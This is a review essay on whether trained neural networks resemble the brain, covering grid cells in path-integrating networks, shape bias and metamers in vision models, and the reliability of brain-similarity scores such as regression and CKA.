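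Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested such claims on more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting point and a stream of velocities in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, and had to report its position. The researchers varied the recurrent unit, activation function, training method and output format. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). A network counted as grid-like if even one unit passed the threshold. The researchers also focused on settings known to produce grids, so the 10% figure probably overstates how often grids would appear under arbitrary settings.

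Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the output format. They did not appear when networks reported coordinates, or a distance and an angle, or when each output unit's response peaked at one location and fell off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The format that produced grids added a ring of suppression around each unit's preferred location. Modellers use these units to represent place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring.

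The ring matters because it builds a preferred spacing into the target. In one dimension, a bell-shaped bump of height α and width σ contains waves of spatial frequency k in proportion to

α·σ·exp(−σ²k²/2).

The Fourier transform of a single Gaussian bump is largest at frequency k = 0, where there is no repeating pattern. Subtracting a lower, wider bump (height α = 0.5, width σ = 2) from one with α = 1 and σ = 1 gives a transform proportional to exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²), which is 0 at k = 0, about 0.47 at k = 1 and about 0.01 at k = 3. The target now has a dominant frequency near 1, and a network can reproduce it efficiently with units whose activity repeats at that frequency.

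The ring alone did not produce grids. Each output unit also needed a single preferred location, and all the units needed the same width, within a narrow range. When the researchers gave the units several preferred locations and varied widths, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as accurately but the grids disappeared. The grids also depended on the exact formula. Earlier papers had described subtracting one Gaussian from another, but their code used a slightly different function. In a dense search of the Gaussian version, one run out of 1,086 produced grids as good as those from the function in the code, and two repeats of that run with different seeds failed. Even the successful networks developed only one module, whose spacing depended on the width the modellers had chosen.

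According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Sorscher and several co-workers took the study as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and replied that their theory already explained when grids should appear. They also presented evidence that grids survive changes in the target's width, and released code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply had tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids remained sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimetres, even in networks as large as those in the reply. They found that the new code used a more elaborate architecture and produced square lattices, which vanished when they reduced dropout, a training technique that randomly silences units. Their main objection was that the theory explained the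 targets and not path integration, since networks without velocity input could also develop grids when trained on those targets.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have proposed their own theory of grid cells, do not consider the need for fine-tuning a decisive objection, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they point to other models in which grids emerge when path integration is combined with accurate coding of position and biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates. In their view, grid cells are a good solution to a problem that involves more than path integration.

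Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to track position by fundamentally different mechanisms, a discrepancy they regard as unresolved. In the best-supported model of the brain's circuit, some cells respond to both a grid of locations and a direction of movement. As the animal moves, these cells shift the activity from one set of grid cells to the next, and measured connections between neurons fit this pattern. In standard trained networks, units that respond in parallel bands across the room seem to do the tracking, and the network can track its position without its grid-like units.

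This supports the conclusion that a brain and a network can solve the same task differently, but it does not show that architecture is the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the output format was decisive, and that format is part of the training objective. In another family of models, movement changes the network's connection weights instead of being an ordinary input. Some of these models develop several modules, as real brains do, but they also use different training objectives.

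### Data and objectives may matter more

A similar objection applies to the experiments with sentences. McCoy and colleagues also trained ordinary and tree-based GRUs on questions that fit only one of the two rules. Both architectures learned whichever rule the questions followed, with 100% accuracy on the first word. The tree-based networks' bias had determined which rule they learned only when the training data fit both.

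Even when the questions are ambiguous, other training data can determine which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on the same question task from 50 seeds, while varying a second exercise in which the network copied statements unchanged. Some statements had a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "The dogs that don't bark do bite". Without any such statements, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-clause rule, but they strongly favoured it when every statement had such a clause. These clauses vary the distance between a subject and its verb, so a network that uses only neighbouring words predicts the verb poorly.

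The training objective also affects which solution a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five objectives for transformers and finds that only language modelling (predicting the next word) consistently led to strong generalisation based on grammatical structure.

These results make it hard to attribute a difference to architecture alone. The LSTMs that McCoy and colleagues trained had also copied statements with a clause in the middle, yet they almost always moved the first auxiliary. But the two studies also used different objectives and different mixtures of sentences, so we can't conclude that the same sentences affect LSTMs and transformers differently.

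The objection weakens the claim that architecture is the main cause of divergence, but it gives little reason to expect a brain and a network to reach the same solution. They also learn from different experience and probably have different objectives. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different objectives can lead to the same solution, so researchers cannot simply infer the brain's objective from its activity. A single objective can also have several solutions, so a network trained on the brain's objective might still reach a different solution from the brain.

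### The direct-fit view

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, give a reason to expect more agreement between brains and artificial networks. They argue that both learn by direct fit, adjusting vast numbers of parameters to fit vast numbers of examples without working out the rules that generated them. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 300 million adjustable synapses. They accept that brains and artificial networks differ considerably in their circuits, learning rules and objectives, but place both in the same family of direct-fit learners.

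Such systems generalise by interpolation, using past examples to handle new cases that lie between them. Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range as accurately as the true formula, but failed outside it. With enough varied examples, nearly everything a learner meets in ordinary life could fall within the range of those examples. They cite FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also recognised people outside its training set. They argue that a network trained this thoroughly mostly reflects the structure of the world, so studying its internal patterns may teach us little about the network itself.

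If this is right, rich data leave much less room for architecture to change the solution, at least within the range the data cover. Outside that range, the data don't determine what the network will do, so the sine example supports the argument from architecture. The range can also differ between a person and a network. Hasson and colleagues note that people know roughly 5,000 faces, and predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it learned from that many people instead of 8 million.

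Dense data may not determine which mechanism a network learns, even within the range the data cover. The navigation networks trained on paths throughout one small room, and most learned to track their position accurately. But only a minority developed anything like grid cells, and the standard networks among that minority seem to track their position differently from the brain.

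## Where do well-fitting models behave unlike people?

Researchers have compared networks with people most thoroughly in vision, because both can label the same images. The best networks are now as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, but clearer differences appear on images that researchers have altered or created. Some recent networks favour shape over texture as strongly as people do, but still make different mistakes from people. The late layers of many networks also respond almost identically to a photograph and to an image that looks like noise to people.

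### Texture, shape and shared mistakes

An image can combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that people label such images by shape while networks label them by texture, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues recount in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Geirhos and colleagues made the images with style transfer, in which a network redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. A viewer's shape bias is

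n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where the two numbers count the images labelled by shape and by texture. Images that the viewer labels as something else are left out.

A second test asks whether a network and a person get the same images wrong. Suppose each labels 80 out of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree in 68% of cases. If they actually share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they agree in 84%. Error consistency compares the two figures:

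κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that the mistakes coincide completely.

Geirhos and colleagues later combined both tests with a measure of accuracy on distorted photographs, sketches, silhouettes and other altered images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing, and chose one of 16 categories. Wolff and colleagues give these results:

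| Viewer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred test images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

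Imagen matches people in shape bias, but its mistakes still differ from people's more than people's mistakes differ from each other's. Its results had led some researchers to suggest that learning to generate images makes a network's vision more human. Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, removing fine detail. When they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose to the human level and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. This left OpenCLIP 0.06 below the human figure for error consistency, compared with 0.12 for Imagen.

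The human eye and early visual pathway also filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. A filter based on measured human contrast sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost as high as with the best blur. So part of the original gap probably arose because the network received detail that people could not use in a 200-millisecond glance.

High accuracy can lower error consistency. A network that makes no mistakes agrees with a person exactly as often as that person is right. This is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average on this benchmark is 0.674, for a network that is right 67% of the time. A network far more accurate than people therefore cannot score well, whatever its mechanism. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes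 a network with stages modelled on areas of the visual cortex. The stage modelled on V2, the second visual area, gave more human-like decisions than the other stages, but the network was substantially less accurate than the comparison networks at the standard recognition task.

The shape test has its own problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. People's apparent preference for shape may therefore partly reflect how hard some textures are to recognise. In other images, the texture hides the shape, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard. The score also doesn't reflect how many images a network gets right. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape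 bias of 0.8, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues made clearer images that show only a shape or only a texture, and agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. Standard convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The two sets show different kinds of object, so the figures don't directly measure whether the networks prefer shape or texture, but the networks clearly use both.

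Training can change a network's preference between shape and texture. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a training method that emphasises edges brought a network's choices close to people's. Shuffling the pieces of an image, which destroys its overall shape, also reduced this network's accuracy more than an ordinary network's. The paper describes the result as a shift in preference, because a network that chooses shape when the cues conflict may still rely on texture.

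### Images that only a network recognises

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. In the cat example, the two photographs that produce the same hidden activity in Network B are metamers for its hidden layer, but not for Network A's.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for much larger networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. Then they started with an image of random noise and used gradient descent to change its pixels, but not the network's weights, until the image produced nearly the same activity in that layer. Because later layers depend only on earlier ones, the network also gave the new image the same label as the photograph. People then tried to assign the new image to one of 16 categories.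 They should succeed if the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when recognising objects.

People usually recognised metamers from early layers, but they were close to chance with metamers from the last layers of all ten standard visual networks. Five of these networks had ranked between 1st and 59th on a benchmark of neural prediction, including the top two, so a network could predict brain responses well and still produce metamers that people could barely recognise. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, with networks trained without category labels, and with networks trained on restyled images to reduce their texture bias.

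Other changes also let people recognise more of the metamers, including an architectural change that smoothed the signal before each step that reduces resolution. But in every network, late-layer metamers remained much harder for people to recognise than natural images. Other networks tended to recognise the metamers that people could, which suggests that each network ignores some differences because of its own peculiarities, not because the task requires it.

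*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to vision transformers. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. Images matched to several convolutional networks at once were recognisable, as expected if the networks' peculiarities differ, but images matched to several ordinary transformers were not. The study used other networks rather than people to judge recognisability, and the networks it tested are small by 2026 standards. The gap therefore persisted in 2025, but these results do not show whether the largest current models share it.

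### Tiny changes and forced disagreements

Besides ignoring some changes that people notice, as metamers show, a network can change its answer in response to an adversarial perturbation, which is a change that people don't notice. Such perturbations work because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit adds 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 increases the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. In the cat network, that would be enough to turn a score of 0 into a confident "cat", although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

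Adversarial training creates such perturbations during training and teaches the network to give the original label anyway. This makes networks less vulnerable, for reasons that researchers still debate, and Feather and colleagues found that it also makes the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise. But across 25 adversarially trained networks, they found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted perturbations and how easily people recognised its metamers. A network can learn to ignore tiny changes, as people do, and still ignore large changes that people would notice.

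In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan and colleagues proposed using disagreements between networks to decide which is more like a person. Their method is to create images that two networks label differently, then ask people to label them. The functions f and g from the discussion of underdetermination show the logic. Both fit the same four responses, but at x = 5, f gives 5 and g gives 1, so an experimenter choosing between them should test a stimulus of strength 5. The measured response can match at most one of the functions, and a response of 3 would count against both.

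This procedure doesn't require anyone to know the correct label in advance, because when two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them must differ from people. An adversarial image may fool both networks in the same way, which doesn't help show which is better. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, Golan and colleagues found that none of their networks fully explained people's judgements. The test images depend on which models are being compared, so newer models have no fixed score to reach. A fair test of a 2026 model would need new images on which it disagrees with the other models being tested.

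### Better recognition, worse prediction of the brain

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted activity in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. They tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys, and the more accurate networks tended to do worse. ResNetv2-152x4, which correctly labelled 84.9% of the photographs in the standard ImageNet test, predicted the recordings no better than ConvNeXt-tiny, which correctly labelled 74.3%.

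Each monkey saw only 14 images, though at many positions, and the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces. But Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of recordings. The range of positions also let them map which parts of each image activated the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and cues associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

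People playing an online game had marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for relying on different parts, a method they called the neural harmonizer. The six networks trained this way predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others and still recognised objects well. Because the six had different architectures, the researchers concluded that architecture is much less of a problem than the data and methods used in training. The experiment shows that changing the training can help a great deal, but they did not compare that gain with what a more brain-like architecture might achieve.

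*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. On the standard benchmark, networks predicted neurons' responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation in those responses, but prediction worsened at higher accuracies. In a separate comparison, 111 networks recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better, but EVA-02, a 2023 network from the top group, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. The most accurate networks also relied on parts of images that people considered unimportant, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

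Later results show that newer models are not always worse models of the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared models with fMRI data from human visual cortex and found that V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models that learn from video without labels, scored highest. With a fitted linear mapping, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. The earlier and later findings can both be true, because fMRI combines signals from huge numbers of neurons and V-JEPA 2 does not learn by labelling photographs. Linsley and colleagues recommend training on data closer to what animals experience. Their evidence suggests that higher ImageNet accuracy does not automatically bring better brain models.

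### Easy questions for the best general models

Visual failures persist even in the largest general AI models that accept both text and images, though these are not designed as models of the brain. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. For example, the models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

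On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This suggests that many of the errors occur when the model extracts information from the image, before reasoning could correct them.

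Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly, so the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy visual tasks in general. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 visual questions, from reading text to tracking objects, that ordinary people can reliably answer.

### The dispute over benchmarks

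*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers and colleagues, 2022) argues that prediction benchmarks can hide failures like these. Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human vision because the networks classify images accurately and predict brain responses and many human errors. The paper objects that these results do not test hypotheses about why a network succeeds. It recommends relying more on controlled psychological experiments, which vary one feature while holding others constant.

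Suppose that in every photograph in a benchmark, how pointed a cat's ears look exactly matches how visible its whiskers are. A network that uses only the ears will then perfectly predict the responses of a person who uses only the whiskers. Changing only the ears would reveal the difference. Correlations in real photographs are less extreme, but texture and shape usually go together, so a network that responds to texture could predict neurons that respond to shape.

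A simulation by Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, supports the concern about benchmarks. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then had each network in turn stand in for people by generating artificial judgements, with as much random variation as real ones, and fitted all 20 networks to these. The network that had generated the judgements predicted them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. This is far above the 5% expected from guessing, but it means that the best predictor in even a very large comparison can be the wrong model. One main reason was that fitting changes how similar a network's representations of different pictures are, which reduces the differences between networks.

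Several replies appeared alongside the critique. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) argues that the failure of some networks does not refute the whole approach. *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023) argues that understanding vision requires shared benchmarks and models that work directly from images. These replies address the claim that deep networks in general are poor models of vision, but they do not rebut the evidence that particular networks fail.

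Malhotra and Bowers argue that networks predict inferotemporal cortex largely because they process backgrounds. In their paper on the NeuroAI Turing Test, Feather and colleagues reply that this region also carries information unrelated to an object's category, so a good model should predict responses to backgrounds too. They also accept that controlled experiments can be part of their test. The most accurate networks responded to background features more strongly than the neurons that Linsley and colleagues recorded. Some background processing may therefore be realistic, but measurements are needed to check whether the amount in a particular network is.

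### Mechanism, experience or test

Metamers help locate where a network's processing diverges from a person's when the two label an image differently. A metamer is an image made to produce the same activity in a given layer as another image, and everything after that layer depends on this activity. If people cannot recognise the metamer, information they use has already been lost by that layer.

Such a difference in processing can come from training as well as architecture. The harmonizer, adversarial training and the emphasis on edges all made networks more like people in some respect without requiring a new architecture. Smoothing the signal within a network, which is a change to its architecture, also made its metamers easier to recognise. People and networks usually differ in both training and architecture, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each.

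Other differences between models and people come largely from the test. Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 without changing any of the network's weights. Its original score therefore reflected the images it received as much as how it recognises objects.

How much a genuine behavioural failure matters also depends on what the model is for. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* distinguishes functional models, which aim to capture a system's main behaviour, from mechanistic models, which aim to recreate how it works. Failing to behave like people counts directly against a functional model of human vision. But Feather and colleagues accept that a mechanistic model can represent an intermediate visual area well even when its final answers differ from people's, as might happen if the failure arises in later processing.

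## Can similarity scores reveal the brain's architecture?

Much of the evidence for a model of a brain area comes from recordings of neural activity, and researchers sometimes use the same recordings to argue about how the brain is built. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites one study that argued for recurrent connections in the visual pathway partly because recurrent networks better predicted the activity of neurons there. It cites another that took the high scores of purely feedforward networks as a sign that feedforward connections are important. Both arguments assume that a network with the brain's architecture will score higher than one without it.

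### From recordings to a ranking

Researchers usually compare networks with a brain area in four steps:

1. They show the same images to an animal or person and to the network, and record how strongly each neuron and each unit responds.
2. Using most of the images, they find a weighted sum of the units in one layer that predicts each neuron's responses.
3. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the actual responses.
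4. They take the median correlation across neurons as the layer's score, keep each network's best layer, and rank the networks.

The second step often uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖².

Here y lists one neuron's responses, and X has a row for each image and a column for each unit. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a layer with thousands of units could usually reproduce any set of responses to a few hundred images. If X′ and y′ hold the responses to the remaining images, the neuron's score is the correlation

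r(X′β, y′).

Testing on new images guards against overfitting, but *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that these images often come from the same domain as the fitting images, such as photographs of natural objects. A high score is then weak evidence that the model will do well on other kinds of image.

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that combines many neural benchmarks with tests of behaviour (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026). Its neural benchmarks typically use a related form of regression that first condenses the units' activity into 25 combinations. They also adjust for noise, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same image. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling by correlating one half of the repeated trials with the other half, then divide the network's score by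 it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives a ceiling of 0.82 for one benchmark of inferotemporal cortex (IT), so a raw score of 0.59 would become 0.59 / 0.82 ≈ 0.72.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole populations without fitting any weights:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Y has a column for each neuron. Researchers first subtract each column's mean from its entries in both X and Y. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between each unit and each neuron, and the denominator rescales the result so that identical populations score 1. CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis.

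### What each score ignores

The two linear networks that add their inputs show how the scores differ. One has the hidden activity (x₁, x₂) and the other (x₁ + x₂, x₂). Suppose the first is the brain and the second is the model. Regression without a penalty predicts both neurons perfectly, because it can recover x₁ by subtracting the model's second unit from its first. Its score doesn't depend on how a layer mixes its features across units. CKA gives 3/√14, or about 0.80, if the two inputs vary equally and independently. It is lower because only rotations, reflections and changes in overall scale leave CKA unchanged.

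However, CKA gives very little weight to faint signals. If a model carries x₁ at full strength and x₂ at a tenth of that strength, its CKA with the same brain is 0.714. If it carries only x₁, its CKA is still 0.707. Regression could predict the brain's second neuron perfectly from the first model but not at all from the second. The problem arises in practice because trained networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how complex or common the features are. *Representation Biases* warns that this could distort comparisons between networks and brains.

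Regression from model to brain also doesn't necessarily penalize a model for having features that the brain lacks, because it can give those features a weight of zero. Neither score measures the connections that produce the activity or the later steps that use it, so Networks B and C from the cat example would get the same score against any brain.

### Six networks in place of a brain

Han and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. In this teacher–student test, researchers fit a model (the student) to that network (the teacher), so they can check the answer against the teacher's architecture.

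They used six candidates. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks without recurrent connections, while CORnet-S is recurrent. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between combining information across patches of the image and across features. Each architecture served in turn as the target. The candidate with the same architecture as the target was trained on the same photographs but started from a different random seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two had identical weights.

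The conditions were much easier than in a real experiment. The correct architecture was always among the candidates, the responses contained no noise, and Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. Single-neuron recordings usually cover only a few hundred neurons across several visual areas.

With 3,200 images of synthetic objects, regression identified the correct architecture for most target layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong candidate had the highest median score. When the target was ResNet18, for example, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A researcher who trusted those scores would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections.

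CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, although some others scored nearly as high. The gap became clear when Han and colleagues used all the units in each target layer, so recording more neurons could make comparisons with real brains more reliable.

To measure how clearly a score separates the right answer from the wrong ones, they defined an identifiability index:

(score of the match − mean score of the others) / (score of the match + mean score of the others).

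If the matching candidate scores 0.90 and the others average 0.84, the index is 0.06 / 1.74 ≈ 0.034. An index of zero means the matching candidate scores the same as the average of the others. A positive index does not guarantee that the matching candidate ranks first. The five wrong candidates could score 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, which also average 0.84, and the one with 0.92 would rank above it.

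The index depended on the images as well as the networks. It was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, even in the early layers that correspond to the first visual areas, V1 and V2. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for those two areas. Part of the difference may come from the number of images, since there were only 135 of texture and noise and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets. Photographs collected from the web worked about as well as photographs from ImageNet, on which the networks had trained.

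Neuroscientists are unlikely to have a candidate that matches the brain exactly, and they usually want to know about a broader feature, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets that were not among the candidates. The average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly in 10 of the 54 target layers with regression, and in 15 with CKA. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped heavily, so someone who tested only one or two networks of each kind could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

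These results don't make the scores useless, but the scores are likely to be less reliable with recordings from a real brain.

### Similar scores from very different networks

Han and colleagues also scored 15 trained networks on Brain-Score's recordings from macaques. Scores varied little in three visual areas, even though the networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. The standard deviation across networks was 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for the later area V4 and 0.016 for IT. The exception was V1, where networks with built-in properties of V1 neurons scored clearly better.

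AlexNet also predicted a monkey's brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If sharing an architecture doesn't raise the score, a network with the brain's architecture might not score higher than other networks.

The score can also change within a single architecture. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues started with the vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard. They changed its weights in small steps that barely affected its output but raised or lowered its ability to predict IT. The altered networks gave the same label as the original to at least 94% of images, yet their scores ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a spread of 0.101. Seven different architectures tested in the same way had a spread of only 0.074.

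That comparison somewhat overstates the range, because the figure of about 0.10 came from the images and recording sites that had guided the changes. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039, or about half the spread across architectures. Because the search was deliberate, the result does not show how much scores vary between ordinary training runs. It does show that a gap of a few hundredths between two architectures need not be due to architecture.

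Studies of the human brain have also found that architecture has little effect on similarity scores. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, used 72 networks to predict fMRI responses in 16 regions of the visual system. Even large differences in architecture, such as whether a network used convolution, made very little difference. The training task had a clearer effect, and networks trained to categorise images or to learn without labels did relatively well. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved prediction substantially, and the improvement carried over to thousands of new images. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues also found that very different architectures could score similarly, and that the variety of training images was the most consistent influence.

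These results could mean that architecture matters little, and that networks with enough training on natural images learn much the same representations. The best support for this interpretation comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke the activity of many networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and tested which ones recurred across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The shared dimensions were the most similar to human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

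The other reading is that architecture does matter but the scores are insensitive to it. The errors that Han and colleagues found support this. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) also supports it. The paper describes networks with the same architecture but different training, which could predict the brain about equally well even though their intermediate layers organised the computation in very different ways. The scores missed these differences due to training, so they could miss differences due to architecture too. Braun and colleagues' simulations suggest how this can happen, since a network's score in them depended mainly on how much unneeded information its hidden layer carried.

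Both readings could be partly true. If scores mainly measure what all good vision networks share, very different networks will get similar scores that reveal little about how any of them works. Chen and Bonner's result fits this reading as well as the first, because networks whose similarity depends on fewer than ten shared dimensions can still differ greatly in other dimensions. Equal scores therefore don't show that the brain's architecture is unimportant.

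The networks also seem to share shortcomings. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI data, using representational similarity analysis instead of regression. The networks did not fully capture how higher visual areas represent real objects, or how either lower or higher areas represent artificial ones. The results were similar regardless of the networks' architecture or training, with or without recurrence. All the networks may therefore lack something that the brain has, and ranking them against each other cannot reveal this.

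Architecture does sometimes affect how well a network predicts brain responses. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports that deeper or recurrent networks predicted human fMRI responses better than shallow networks without recurrence. The comparison groups depth and recurrence together, so it can't show whether the brain areas depend on recurrent connections.

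### Comparing models with the variation between brains

Several groups have proposed stricter comparisons. Nobody knows how high a plain similarity score should be, so Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, which sets a target by comparing brains with one another.

Researchers choose a measure of difference in behaviour or neural activity. They calculate it between every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of results and the model's differences are not systematically larger. Suppose one monkey's IT responses predict another's with scores between 0.60 and 0.70. A model that predicts the monkeys' responses with scores around 0.65 would pass, although its predictions are far from perfect, while one with scores around 0.50 would probably fail.

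Feather and colleagues report that some models reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals on common benchmarks of macaque IT, human fMRI and mouse visual cortex. The best models fall far short on other data, such as recordings from the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates.

A model can pass because the data are too limited. Noisy recordings and small samples make brains look less alike, which lowers the score a model needs to pass, and with only a few animals a statistical test may miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues accept that many models may pass on poor data, but they see this as a fault of the data and a reason to collect more. They add that a model could even score higher than the similarity between individuals, because it resembles an average brain more than any one brain does.

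The test also doesn't distinguish between models that pass it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 models with fMRI data from ten people who watched 1,102 short videos. It treated a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. For most brain regions, several models were equivalent by this criterion, despite having different architectures, objectives and training data.

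Activity in each brain region resembles activity in some regions more than in others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. The study therefore also required a model of V1 to have V1's pattern of similarity to the other regions, so it should not predict much later visual areas as well as it predicts V1. This requirement ruled out many candidates, including the V-JEPA 2 models for most regions, even though they had the highest overall scores. No model reproduced the patterns as well as one person's brain reproduced another's. The method compares more of the activity, but it still doesn't test how the activity arises.

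### Changing how researchers map models to brains

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models with brains using the strictest kind of mapping that still matches one animal's brain to another's as accurately as possible. A mapping that is too flexible makes different brain areas look alike, but one that is too strict fails to match the same area in two individuals. Matching single units to single neurons was too strict in both mice and humans.

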